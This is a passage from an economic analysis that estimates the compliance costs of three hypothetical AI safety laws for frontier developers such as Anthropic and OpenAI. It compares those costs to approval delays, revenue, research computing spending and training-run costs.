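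The cost of a long delay is harder to estimate. A developer that releases three models a year has about four months between them. If approval took 180 days, the next model would be ready before the regulator had cleared the last one, and the developer might skip a release. Multiplying the days of delay by $4 million would then be a poor estimate of the cost.

The thresholds also depend on the developer's size, because a delay costs less when the developer has less revenue. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that OpenAI's revenue was running at over $40 billion a year in August. On the same assumptions, a day's delay would cost OpenAI about $2.4 million, and the threshold for Law B with a full programme would be 1.1 days.

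For a company just above the state laws' revenue threshold, staff and security costs are a bigger concern than delay, whereas the reverse is true for Anthropic. With $600 million in revenue, the smaller company would lose about $35,000 for each day of delay. If its cash costs under Law B were the same as Anthropic's, delay would have to last 76 days to exceed them with a full programme, and 334 days with a small one.

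### Revenue, research spending or one training run

The same central estimates can look trivial or alarming as percentages. The table includes cash, opportunity cost and fees.

| Developer and law | Total | Share of revenue ($68 billion) | Share of research computing ($10 billion) | Share of one training run ($400 million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full programme, A | $0.8 million | 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.2% |
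| Full programme, B | $31 million | 0.05% | 0.3% | 8% |
| Full programme, C | $395 million | 0.6% | 4% | 99% |
| Small programme, A | $1.7 million | 0.002% | 0.02% | 0.4% |
| Small programme, B | $96 million | 0.1% | 1% | 24% |
| Small programme, C | $460 million | 0.7% | 5% | 115% |

An opponent of Law C could truthfully say that it costs as much as training a frontier model, and a supporter that it costs 0.6% of revenue.

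Compliance cost as a percentage of revenue shows whether the company can afford the law. The percentage of research spending shows whether compliance could noticeably slow the company's work, which matters if compliance uses the same engineers and chips. The percentage of a training run's cost is most useful for deciding whether to train one more model, but then it should count only the compliance costs that model would add. Comparing a whole year's compliance costs with a single run overstates the burden. Law C with a full programme costs 33% of what all three of the developer's runs cost together.

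The cost of a training run also understates what a model costs to develop, because it leaves out failed experiments and most staff costs. By Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI in 2024, a cost equal to 10% of spending on final training runs would have been only 1% of spending on research computing.

Anthropic is growing so fast that the cost of a law as a share of revenue depends on the period used to measure revenue. The $68 billion figure is third-quarter revenue multiplied by four. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026) gives a figure for the previous twelve months that implies revenue of about $35 billion. On that basis, Law C with a full programme costs 1.1% of revenue instead of 0.6%. The cost as a share of computing spending also depends on the period. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure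 Expense* (2026) covers the first half of the year, and Anthropic spent more than that in the third quarter alone.

Training costs have risen too, so percentages based on older training runs are a poor guide to what new laws cost. Law B's cash costs with a full programme are 0.7% of the cost of a $400 million training run, but would have been almost 7% of the cost of training GPT-4.
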